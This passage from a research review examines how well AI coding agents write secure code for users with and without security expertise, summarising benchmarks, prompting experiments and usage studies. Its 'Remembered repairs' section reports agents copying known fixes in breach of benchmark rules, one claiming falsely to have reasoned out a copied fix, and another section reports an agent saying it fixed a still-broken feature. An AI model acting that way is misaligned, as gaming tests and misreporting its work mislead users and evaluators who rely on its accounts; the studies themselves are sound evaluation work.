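As a side effect, the security paragraph increased the number of dependencies (ready-made packages of other people's code) that the apps listed. The average rose from 3.2 to 6.3 per app for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex.

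| Scanner findings in all 400 apps | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the app's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about packages | 198 | 344 |

The agents' own code had about half as many high-severity findings, but the packages they added had many more. Andročec traced this increase to a larger number of packages, since the number of warnings per package did not rise.

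Some of the packages were unnecessary, because the agents treated the listed protections as features to build. The simplest specification asked for a page that greets visitors by the name they type. The page needs no accounts, but the security paragraph still required scrambled passwords and secure login cookies. Andročec compared 38 pairs of apps whose specifications involved no users or logins. Of the apps built without the security paragraph, 17 listed a package for logins or sessions, compared with 36 of those built with it.

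The choice of package also seemed to matter. Three popular packages, which handle passwords, sessions and databases, accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came solely from newly added packages. Other packages do the same jobs without the components that triggered the warnings. Among the apps that used at least one package for these jobs, the 12 that used only the alternatives had no high-severity warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec noticed this pattern afterwards and did not assign the packages at random, so it is a promising lead but doesn't establish that the choice of package caused the difference.

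Andročec suggests naming the better packages in the prompt. An ordinary user would not know which ones to name, but an expert could add them to the paragraph once, and everyone who copied it would benefit.

### What a scanner finding is worth

The drop of a third is in scanner findings, and Andročec did not confirm that any of them could be exploited. A finding may not be a vulnerability, because the scanner may have misread the code or flagged a package with a known flaw when the app never uses the faulty part. Other findings concern a missing extra layer of protection, such as a setting that makes browsers apply stricter security rules, and its absence does harm only if something else goes wrong. Findings of this kind made up much of the reduction.

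Scanners also can't tell who should see which order, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction about users' own data had any effect.

A smaller study by the same researcher, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), gives an idea of how scanner findings compare with flaws that a person has checked. Andročec had Claude Code build six web apps twice, once with a section of security requirements and once without. After running the scanners, Andročec tested the twelve programs by hand, including by trying to open other users' data and change prices.

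Of 85 candidate findings, 10 were false, including the most serious scanner alert. Only the manual tests revealed the most serious real flaw. One app used a secret written into its code to sign the tokens that prove who is logged in, so an attacker could forge a token for any user.

The apps built without the security section had 51 confirmed findings, 13 of high or critical severity, while those built with it had 24, none of them that serious. This is better evidence that such a paragraph prevents real flaws, including missing access checks. But there were only six pairs of apps, the agent built each version once, and one person made all the judgements.

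### Which requests need no diagnosis

The two main experiments can't show whether a short phrase or a long paragraph works better, because they measured different things. Deng and colleagues tested whether one confirmed flaw came back when an agent added a feature to an existing app. They did not count other flaws the agent might have introduced, and a run could count as clean even if the feature didn't work. Andročec counted everything the scanners reported in apps built from scratch.

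Andročec expects a security paragraph to help most at the start of a project, when the agent is choosing how the app will handle logins, cookies and secrets, and less when the agent is changing an existing app. However, the phrase "ready for production" worked in existing apps, which suggests that a general request can still be worth making later.

| Request | What the user must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
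| "Make it ready for production" | Nothing about security | Known flaws returned in 11.0% of runs instead of 25.7% |
| Install a security skill | That such skills exist | 11.9% instead of 25.7% |
| Paste in a fixed security paragraph | Where to find one | About a third fewer scanner findings, and twice as many packages |
| "Review your changes", in the original prompt | Nothing about security | 23.8% instead of 25.7% |
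| "Does it contain any bugs?", after the work | Nothing about security | Agents identified 64% to 76% of the flaws they had written |
| Describe in technical detail how to build the feature | Engineering | 45.7% instead of 25.7% |

None of the first five requests requires the user to diagnose anything, and the only one that requires engineering knowledge did the most harm. In these experiments, a user could prevent many flaws without understanding them. This counts against the strong form of the claim, although preventing a flaw differs from repairing one. The results are less informative about the weak form, because neither experiment included a user who understood the particular flaw and told the agent how to avoid it.

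General requests also have limits. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers had picked tasks that agents kept failing, a reminder to follow good security practice made almost no difference. Even with the best request in the table, 23 of 210 runs still had the old flaw, and an owner could not have told from the finished app whether it came from one of those runs.

Both experiments also left out a plain description of what each kind of user should be allowed to do, which a non-expert could easily add to a prompt. The researchers instead tested general phrases, technical instructions and a standard list of protections.

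## Naming the weakness before the code is written

A user with some security training might recognise that a request is risky and name the type of weakness to avoid, without knowing what the finished code should look like. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such a hint helps. Its benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects. Human programmers had once written each feature with a vulnerability, which they later fixed.

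### Turning an old repair into a feature request

The researchers started from about 20,000 recorded security repairs and kept those in which the programmers had also changed the project's tests. They then built each task in five steps:

1. They restored the project to its state just before the repair, when the feature worked but was vulnerable.
2. An AI agent deleted the feature's code.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature. It described what the feature should do and did not mention security.
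4. A third agent checked every line of the repaired code against the request. If a line went beyond what the request reasonably implied, the process started again with a larger deletion.
5. The researchers ran the functional and security tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both, the vulnerable version had to fail only the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

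Five engineers checked whether the security tests would accept secure solutions that differed from the original fix, and rewrote many tests that might have rejected them. The average task requires 175 lines of changes in a project of 236,000 lines.

A solution counts as secure only if it passes both kinds of test, so an agent can't succeed by simply blocking every user.

One task, taken from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, is to write the function that checks a typed password against the stored, scrambled copy. Scrambling is deliberately slow, to hinder guessing. Django scrambles the typed password even when the username doesn't exist or the account has no usable password, so that every failed login takes about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4, working in the harness SWE-agent, wrote a function that correctly rejected logins to accounts without a usable password, but did so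 immediately. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist, then target their owners.

A site owner would never notice this weakness by trying to log in, and it isn't a business rule the owner could have stated. Someone who knew that response times can leak information might have warned the agent.

### Three kinds of warning

Zhao and colleagues ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 on all 186 tasks under three conditions. The prompt always included a general reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". In one condition, the agent also had to pick the most relevant weaknesses before it started, from a list of the benchmark's CWE types. In another, the researchers told the agent the correct type.

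| Prompt | Worked | Worked and were secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% (106 tasks) | 11.8% (22) | 21% |
| Reminder, and the agent chose likely types | 50.0% (93) | 14.5% (27) | 29% |
| Reminder, and the correct type | 55.4% (103) | 15.1% (28) | 27% |

Giving the agent the correct weakness type produced only six more secure solutions than the reminder alone, and part of that difference could be chance. The agent produced almost as many secure solutions when it guessed the types itself, but 13 fewer solutions worked, seemingly because thinking about so many weaknesses distracted it from the feature.

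The agent's guesses help to explain why the correct type helped so little. It chose 7.2 types per task on average, while a typical task had one correct type. Zhao and colleagues found that its choices included 67% of the correct types for the secure solutions and 56% for those that worked but were insecure. So more than half the time that the agent wrote a working but vulnerable feature, it had already named the weakness.

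Yan and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o just the name of a weakness nearly eliminated that weakness from its code, but their short exercises probably had only one obvious place for the flaw. In a real project, the agent still has to work out where an attacker could get in.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, tried more detailed hints. They wrote hints at four levels, each of which added to the one before:

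1. the type of weakness
2. the property that the code must preserve
3. a way to check it
4. specific attack inputs and the correct response to each

Telling the agent only the type of weakness barely improved security. Giving it the full set of details helped more, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The paper concludes that the agent's difficulty is in working out how a type of weakness specifically threatens the code it is writing. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that only advice specific to the task prevented most flaws.

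Knowing only the category of a weakness therefore helps the user less than one might expect. For the Django task, the sentence "a failed login must take the same time for every account" would probably have helped more than the official name of the weakness, but writing it requires a much better understanding of the problem.

### Training agents to look for hidden risks

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SusVibes, wanted agents to do this without the user's help. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a much smaller open model, on SusVibes. Even when its code worked, the agent using Qwen was less than half as likely as the one using GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the hidden risk.

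They also examined 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Solutions were more likely to be secure if the agent had planned for the weakness in question (a correlation of 0.29), written a protection against it (0.47) or tested for it (0.20). However, security tests of any kind had a slightly negative correlation with security (−0.19). This may be because riskier tasks prompt more testing, but the result suggests that a user should not be reassured just because an agent reports running security tests.

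The researchers then trained the smaller model, starting with examples of four tasks: building a feature from an ordinary request, building one with a security hint, identifying the risks in a request, and writing a test that distinguishes vulnerable code from secure code. After that, they tried two further methods.

The first method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that earn higher rewards. Code earned 1 if it worked and was secure, 0.5 if it worked but was not secure, and a negative reward if it did not work. In the second method, a copy of the model received the detailed hints, but the model being trained did not. The copy assessed each piece of the trained model's output, and training moved that model's choices towards the copy's.

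Wang and colleagues tested the results on SusVibes and on *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of web back ends, the part of an app that runs on the server. *BaxBench* combines 28 app descriptions with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. The table covers only tasks whose types of weakness did not appear in the training.

| Tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained with rewards | Trained with hints |
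|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (78) | Worked | 20.5% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| SusVibes (78) | Worked and were secure | 7.7% | 15.4% | 19.2% |
| BaxBench (140) | Worked | 31.4% | 39.3% | 40.0% |
| BaxBench (140) | Worked and were secure | 10.7% | 17.9% | 13.6% |

A model learns little from rewards if it rarely succeeds. On the training tasks that resembled SusVibes, only about 15% of attempts earned the full reward, compared with 30% on those that resembled BaxBench. This is probably why hints worked better for SusVibes and rewards for BaxBench.

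The model kept its ordinary programming ability after the security training, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of general software repair, rose from 60.9% to as much as 65.0%. The security of its code is still poor in absolute terms, but it improved without requiring anything new from the user. Even much stronger models have room to improve on BaxBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working back end in only 57.9% of the 392 tasks.

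### Newer models on the same kind of task

Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has since tested newer models on an extended version of SusVibes, with 200 tasks from 108 projects. Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents, so it benefits if people think those agents are insecure. As in the original experiment, agents are told to follow good security practice but not that a vulnerability is involved.

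| Harness and model | Date of result | Worked | Worked and were secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

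The best secure score rose from 24.0% in spring 2026 to 37.4% by September. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) gives 36.9% for Fable 5.1, which is one task lower. The progress between generations is obvious here, although Deng and colleagues' replay experiment had found no clear advantage for a stronger model over a mid-range one. The harness also matters, since the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code, while Endor Labs measured 29% for it in Cursor.

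One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely resembles the leaking shop. It involved the error log of Home Assistant, a program that controls home devices. The original programmers had published the log as an ordinary file, which skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Nobody had told the agent that the log was sensitive. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes how the agent read the code for serving files, found that it bypassed the login, and put the log on a page that required one. The job took 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66.

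A user can't tell whether a feature is secure from the fact that it works. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, points out that 156 of Fable 5.1's solutions worked, but only 67 of those were secure. The whole run cost $672. If an engineer at $100 an hour spent half an hour reviewing each working solution, the review would cost $7,800. The hourly rate and review time are Haynes's assumptions, and his employer sells an alternative, but an owner who can't read code would have to pay somebody else for any such review.

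### Remembered repairs

The repairs behind these tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in its training data. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports 182 confirmed cases in which agents broke the rules by recovering an existing repair instead of working one out. In 137 of them, the agent had apparently remembered the repair. Some solutions reproduced long comments from the original repair word for word, or cited CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task.

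In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the code among the installed packages. It wrote that the copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", but its earlier work contained no such reasoning. It then copied the code exactly.

Endor Labs counts memorized fixes as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. GPT-6 Astra had no confirmed cases of memorization. The adjusted scores may be slightly too low, because a model that had memorized a fix might also have been able to work it out. They are still a better guide than the unadjusted scores for the owner of a new app, because the app's flaws have no published fixes to memorize.

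Models can reproduce vulnerabilities from memory as well as fixes. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by each of six models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its flaw.

### What one sentence adds with newer models

SusVibes can't show what happens when a user never mentions security, because every prompt included a security reminder. Wu and colleagues left the reminder out of their 450 tasks, which they built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, an agent had to fill in a missing function, write whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project.

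The six models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. The researchers then repeated the experiment with four models, adding one sentence that asked for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Worked | Worked and were secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
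| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the sentence added 15 to 21 points with almost no loss of working code. This is a much bigger gain than Guo and colleagues got from a reminder or Zhao and colleagues got from naming the weakness. The experiments used different models and tasks, but a capable model seems to have learned a lot about security that it applies only when someone asks.

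The remaining failures were more common for some types of weakness than others. Without the reminder, the models did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that was both working and secure. Careful programmers routinely include most memory safety protections. The rate was 18.3% for access control. For information exposure, where a program reveals data that it should withhold, only one of 144 attempts succeeded. The reminder hardly helped there, even for the models that benefited most overall.

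Wu and colleagues explain that the correct behaviour in such cases depends on a policy missing from the request. An owner who states that policy may therefore help most where the models are weakest, although the researchers did not test this.

### Has secure coding kept pace?

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, reports almost no progress. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested over four years. GPT-5.5, the best of the 11 models added in summer 2026, scored 68%, and six of the others scored between 50% and 53%.

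These figures come from 80 small tasks, each requiring a model to complete one function. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the prompts don't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner checks the results. The tasks cover only four types of weakness. Models passed 82% of the tasks on keeping visitors' input out of database commands, but only 15% of those on keeping harmful code out of web pages.

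Veracode contrasts its flat security scores with a rise in correct syntax to more than 95%. Correct syntax only means that a computer can read the code, so the rise does not show how often the code works. The security scores show what models do with a bare request for one function. Endor Labs' results are better evidence about agents because they come from running tests on features in real projects. Those results show a clear improvement.

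Whether security improved faster than functionality depends on the measure. From Claude Sonnet 4 to Fable 5.1, both in Claude Code, the share of requests that produced working code rose by 42 percentage points, while the share that produced working and secure code rose by 31. In relative terms, security improved faster, and a working solution became about three times as likely to be secure.

But the share of requests that produced working, vulnerable code also rose, from 39% to 50%. The older model often failed to build the feature, which its user would have noticed. The newer one usually succeeds, so a user who accepts whatever works will end up with a hidden flaw more often, at least on requests as risky as these.

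## How much the user's expertise matters in practice

Researchers wrote the prompts in most of the experiments so far. The results show what a particular request can achieve, but not what people ask for on their own or whether those who know more get better results. Usage data and experiments with human participants can help answer both questions, but most of this evidence is about whether the software worked rather than whether it was secure.

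### Expertise and success in 400,000 sessions

The largest source is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It analyses about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people held with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the transcripts themselves but used a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer a fixed set of questions about each one.

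The model rated how much expertise the user showed on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude the user. Each rating applies to a task rather than a person. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert at the task of writing a bookkeeping script, because the accountant knows exactly which rules it must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner at that task. The owner of the leaking web shop might look like an expert when explaining how refunds work and a novice an hour later when asking about database rules.

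The model also judged whether each user had achieved the goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model judged it successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. The analysis left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
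|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

A session had "trouble" if its transcript showed something going wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. An "abandoned" session is one that failed without producing any code. The comparisons account for differences in the type, subject and estimated value of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

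These figures support the weak form of the claim, because novices did worse on every measure, particularly after something had gone wrong. Most of the improvement was between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. The figures give less support to the strong form, because novices achieved at least part of their goal in 60% of the sessions where something went wrong, although a partial success may have left the original fault in place.

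Novices and experts also got stuck on different problems. The estimated value of a troubled task roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top, which suggests experts were struggling with harder work. Anthropic thinks this difference may explain part of the gap in recovery rates. It could equally make the gap look smaller than it is, since harder problems should make recovery less likely.

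### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as the project's files and the user's vocabulary. In sessions that changed at least one line of code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

All ten of the largest occupational groups had success rates within seven percentage points of software workers', and managers' rate was slightly higher than software workers'. This may be because managers are good at delegating. They may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

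Domain expertise therefore seems to matter more than a background in coding. This fits how users and the agent divided the work. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. Someone who knows the subject well can make good planning decisions without reading any code.

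However, occupation is a poor guide to whether someone can read code. Many scientists and financial analysts have programmed for years, and people who choose a coding agent are probably more technical than most of their colleagues. The success rate of people who can't read code is therefore probably lower than the 29%.

### How the ratings can mislead

The same transcript provided both the expertise rating and the outcome, so some behaviour can affect both. A user who asks Claude to run the tests may get a higher expertise rating, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success.

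Suppose that everyone achieves their goal in 80% of sessions, whatever their expertise. Suppose also that a successful session contains hard evidence 40% of the time if the user asked for tests and 20% of the time otherwise. With these invented numbers, a gap appears anyway:

| Rating | Sessions in which the user asks for tests | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 25% | 80% × (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20%) = 20% |
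| Expert | 75% | 80% × (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20%) = 28% |

This can't explain all of the difference, because novices were still 14 or 15 points behind on partial success, which needed no hard evidence. But it is a reason to give more weight to the gap between 77% and 91% than to the headline result that experts succeed twice as often.

Anthropic also sells the tool it was studying. Its sales benefit from the finding that people in other professions do almost as well as programmers, though not from the finding that novices do much worse. The company acknowledges that it could not see whether anyone went on to use the code, and that a model's reading of a long transcript is hard to check. The model's ratings agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions.

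The biggest limitation for this report's question is that the measure of success did not include security. Suppose the shop's owner asks for an order page, opens it, writes "perfect, thanks" and has Claude save the change. That would count as a verified success even if the page let any customer read a stranger's order. By the same standard, building EnrichLead could have counted as a success until the attacks.

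### Fewer sessions spent fixing code

The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. One encouraging explanation is that newer models make fewer mistakes, or correct them while building a feature, so users don't have to start a separate session to fix them.

But the share could also have fallen because people found other uses for the agent. If 33 of 100 sessions were for fixing code, and the total grew to 174 while those 33 stayed the same, the share would fall to 19% without any reduction in bugs. Deploying and running software did rise from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the shares alone don't show how much each contributed.

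Even a real fall would only concern faults that somebody had noticed.

### Agents rarely ask and users often object

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions that other researchers can examine. They released the first set in April 2026, and by September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had chosen to install Entire, a tool that records sessions and tracks whether a person or an agent wrote each line of code. As open-source developers, they probably knew much more about programming than the shop's owner, but they still had to correct their agents constantly.

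Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. Baumann and colleagues sorted the objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. Reporting a failure takes the least expertise. In one session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, but the user could see that it was still broken and replied with a screenshot.

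An agent may fail to fix a problem even when the user's objection is accurate. In another session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

Coding agents rarely ask questions, which is a particular problem for people with domain expertise but no engineering knowledge. The shop's owner could say at once who should be able to open an order, but if the agent doesn't ask, she has to realise by herself that the rule needs stating.

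The researchers also ran the scanner Semgrep on the code before and after each saved change. The table shows the findings per 1,000 added lines.

| Who wrote the saved code | Share of sessions | Findings introduced | Findings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| People and the agent | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, more than 99% of it | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

At these rates, a 20,000-line app would have about nine findings if an agent had written nearly all of it, and two or three otherwise. Human involvement may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned the work at random. Developers may have given agents whole web apps, where a scanner has more to find, and written other kinds of code themselves. Semgrep also misses the kind of access-control flaw that affects the shop.

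Some users still reviewed the work in the sessions in the last row, which Baumann and colleagues call "vibe coding". The most common pattern, found in 36.7% of vibe coding sessions, was that the user had a stable goal and kept correcting the details. The table therefore groups sessions by who typed the code and doesn't measure who understood it.

### Building apps without seeing the code

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that set 100 students in Zurich the same task and measured their skills separately. The students built small web apps by typing requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and trying out the results. The platform hid the code, so nobody could read or edit it.

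The students copied a sample app in one task and added a feature to an existing app in another. The third task involved an app with no familiar purpose, so they had to describe it feature by feature instead of naming it. A researcher graded each feature without knowing whose app it was. The students also took tests of computer science and general reasoning, and wrote an essay to show how clearly they could write.

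| Skill | Correlation with the quality of the apps | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (could be chance) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for. Computer science accounted for about 15% of the variation between students and writing for about 8%, so most of the variation had other sources.

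Computer science helped even though the students never saw the code. It may have made them better at dividing a request into parts, or at guessing from the app's behaviour what had gone wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Feldman and Anderson, in which even a little computer science training improved people's prompts. Even when a non-programmer's prompt had worked, it failed more than half the time if someone submitted it again.

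This doesn't necessarily conflict with the small gap between occupations in Anthropic's data. Claude Code's users brought their own tasks, often from subjects they knew well, whereas the students all built apps that someone else had chosen. Removing the benefit of domain expertise would make other skills look more important. All the students had also taken an introductory computing course, so the experiment doesn't show how a complete beginner would do.

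### Working code that its author doesn't understand

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested what students learn about a program when an agent writes it. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe with a larger board and two moves per turn. They randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools, both running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the files and gave only short, general examples, so its users had to write the code themselves.

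The students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about the code they had just submitted, with only short extracts of it to look at.

| Question | Correct, agent users | Correct, chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts does your code contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
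| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would the website do if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The large gap in the second row is unsurprising, because people recognise code that they typed. The third row is more worrying, because the agent's users were less able to say what the code did even with it in front of them. The last row shows practically no difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that either those questions were too easy or people who work with an agent can understand how a website behaves without understanding its code.

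The students had also taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. Those with higher scores built more accurate games with the chatbot, but scores made no clear difference to the games built with the agent, although they still predicted how well the agent's users understood the code. About 79% of the prompts to the agent simply copied requirements from the instructions. With a capable enough agent, a weaker programmer could therefore get an equally good result on a small, clearly specified task.

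Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, and two effects seem to have cancelled out. In a statistical model, the agent's users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code but lost about 20 from understanding it less well.

Understanding the code clearly helped when the agent was no longer available. But an owner with a broken shop usually still has the agent, and the experiment did not test whether someone who understands the code gets better repairs from the agent.

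### Confidence in insecure code

The best-known experiment on AI assistance and security, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. The researchers gave 47 people short programming tasks that were easy to solve insecurely. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The assistant used OpenAI's Codex model of the time, which wrote code for people to copy. Unlike today's Codex agent, it could not edit files or run tests.

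| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a piece of text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in C, had inconclusive results. The groups were so small that each person without the assistant accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, the difference across all the tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

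On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their solutions were secure. Within that group, those who trusted the assistant more tended to do worse. On the file task, those who wrote insecure code rated their trust in the assistant 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure code. Trust may have led people to check less, or people with more security knowledge may have been both more suspicious of the assistant and better at the task.

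Some evidence suggests that security knowledge made people more careful. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions into their answers, while those with it copied 7%. The pattern was similar on the encryption task but not on the signing task. Participants who had taken a security course also tended to write more secure code overall, though the evidence for this is borderline.

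One careful participant still missed a security flaw. The participant got code for the signing task from the assistant, worked out from the error messages that a line was missing, and wrote tests to check the result. The code was insecure but passed the tests, because they checked only whether it worked.

The table is weak evidence about today's models, which write much better code. The finding about confidence may have held up better, because people still tend to judge software by whether it works, but this experiment can't show whether users are as overconfident now. Participants also had to show that they could read simple code to take part, so none of them resembled the shop's owner.

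### Aware of the risk but less likely to check

Many people without programming experience know that AI-written code can be faulty, so overconfidence is only part of the problem. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software with AI. A third were non-developers, a third novice programmers and a third professionals. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the median ratings.

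| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code can look right and hide deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I let the AI write most of the code and seldom intervene | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I give the AI detailed context, such as examples or files | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again and don't debug by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't follow the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

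The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance, as could those for every other statement about the quality of AI-written code. The groups differed more in how often they checked the code before using it. About 45% of the professionals said they always did, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

Fawzy and colleagues describe this as a possible gap between perceiving a risk and acting on it. They also looked at which part of experience mattered. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI were more likely to check the code and less likely to respond to an error with another prompt. Once the analysis included such habits, being a professional no longer mattered. None of the factors they examined clearly predicted who gave up.

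The researchers didn't ask how often prompting again worked, so the survey doesn't show that it is a bad strategy. It is often the only one a non-developer has. The survey also relies on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Even the groups are somewhat uncertain, since 25 of the 96 people who described their programming experience twice, about four weeks apart, put themselves in a different group the second time.

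### Skills that don't require reading code

**Stating requirements.** The evidence is strongest for this skill. Anthropic's results suggest that knowing what the software must do helps, and the students who used an agent needed little more than the written requirements. Technical language seems to matter less. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite an analysis of novices' prompts by Lucchetti and colleagues, which found that the information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary did. After their experiment with detailed prompts, Deng and colleagues advise users to leave out technical details they don't fully understand.

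**Describing symptoms.** Lucchetti and colleagues also found that rewording a failed prompt without adding information rarely helped, though people who were stuck often did it. The shop's owner could say which account she had used, what she clicked, what she expected and what appeared, rather than repeat "it's still broken" in different words. Experienced developers do much the same. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 of them work with agents and surveyed another 99. Clear context and explicit instructions were among the prompting strategies the developers most often favoured, and one described giving the agent file names and error messages to keep its changes small.

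The evidence that this skill matters is indirect, because none of these experiments gave the same agent both a good and a bad description of the same fault. The advantage of a good description must also depend on the model, since an agent that can open the shop and click through it needs less help.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asking agents whether their code contained bugs revealed most of the flaws. When asked instead to explain the code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the program with a similar vulnerability. An owner who asks "why did you do it this way?" may therefore learn about a second place that needs fixing.

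However, the evidence has to show whether the flaw is present. A demonstration that the order page works would be as falsely reassuring to the shop's owner as the tests of the signing code were in 2022. She would have to ask what happens when one customer requests another's order.

Even professional developers sometimes judge a program by what it does, without reading all of its code. Nine of the developers whom Huang and colleagues observed were working in areas they knew, and they reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, who had unfamiliar tasks, told the agent what they needed and did not always read the code it wrote, but they checked its decisions and the program's output closely and sceptically.

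An owner can watch a program's output too, and can often recognise a wrong price or a missing order sooner than an engineer would. But the three developers also relied on engineering knowledge. Two refused to let the agent install new packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, to find out why the AI's code was not working correctly. The shop's owner would have had no reason to object to the packages, because the shop would have looked the same with or without them.

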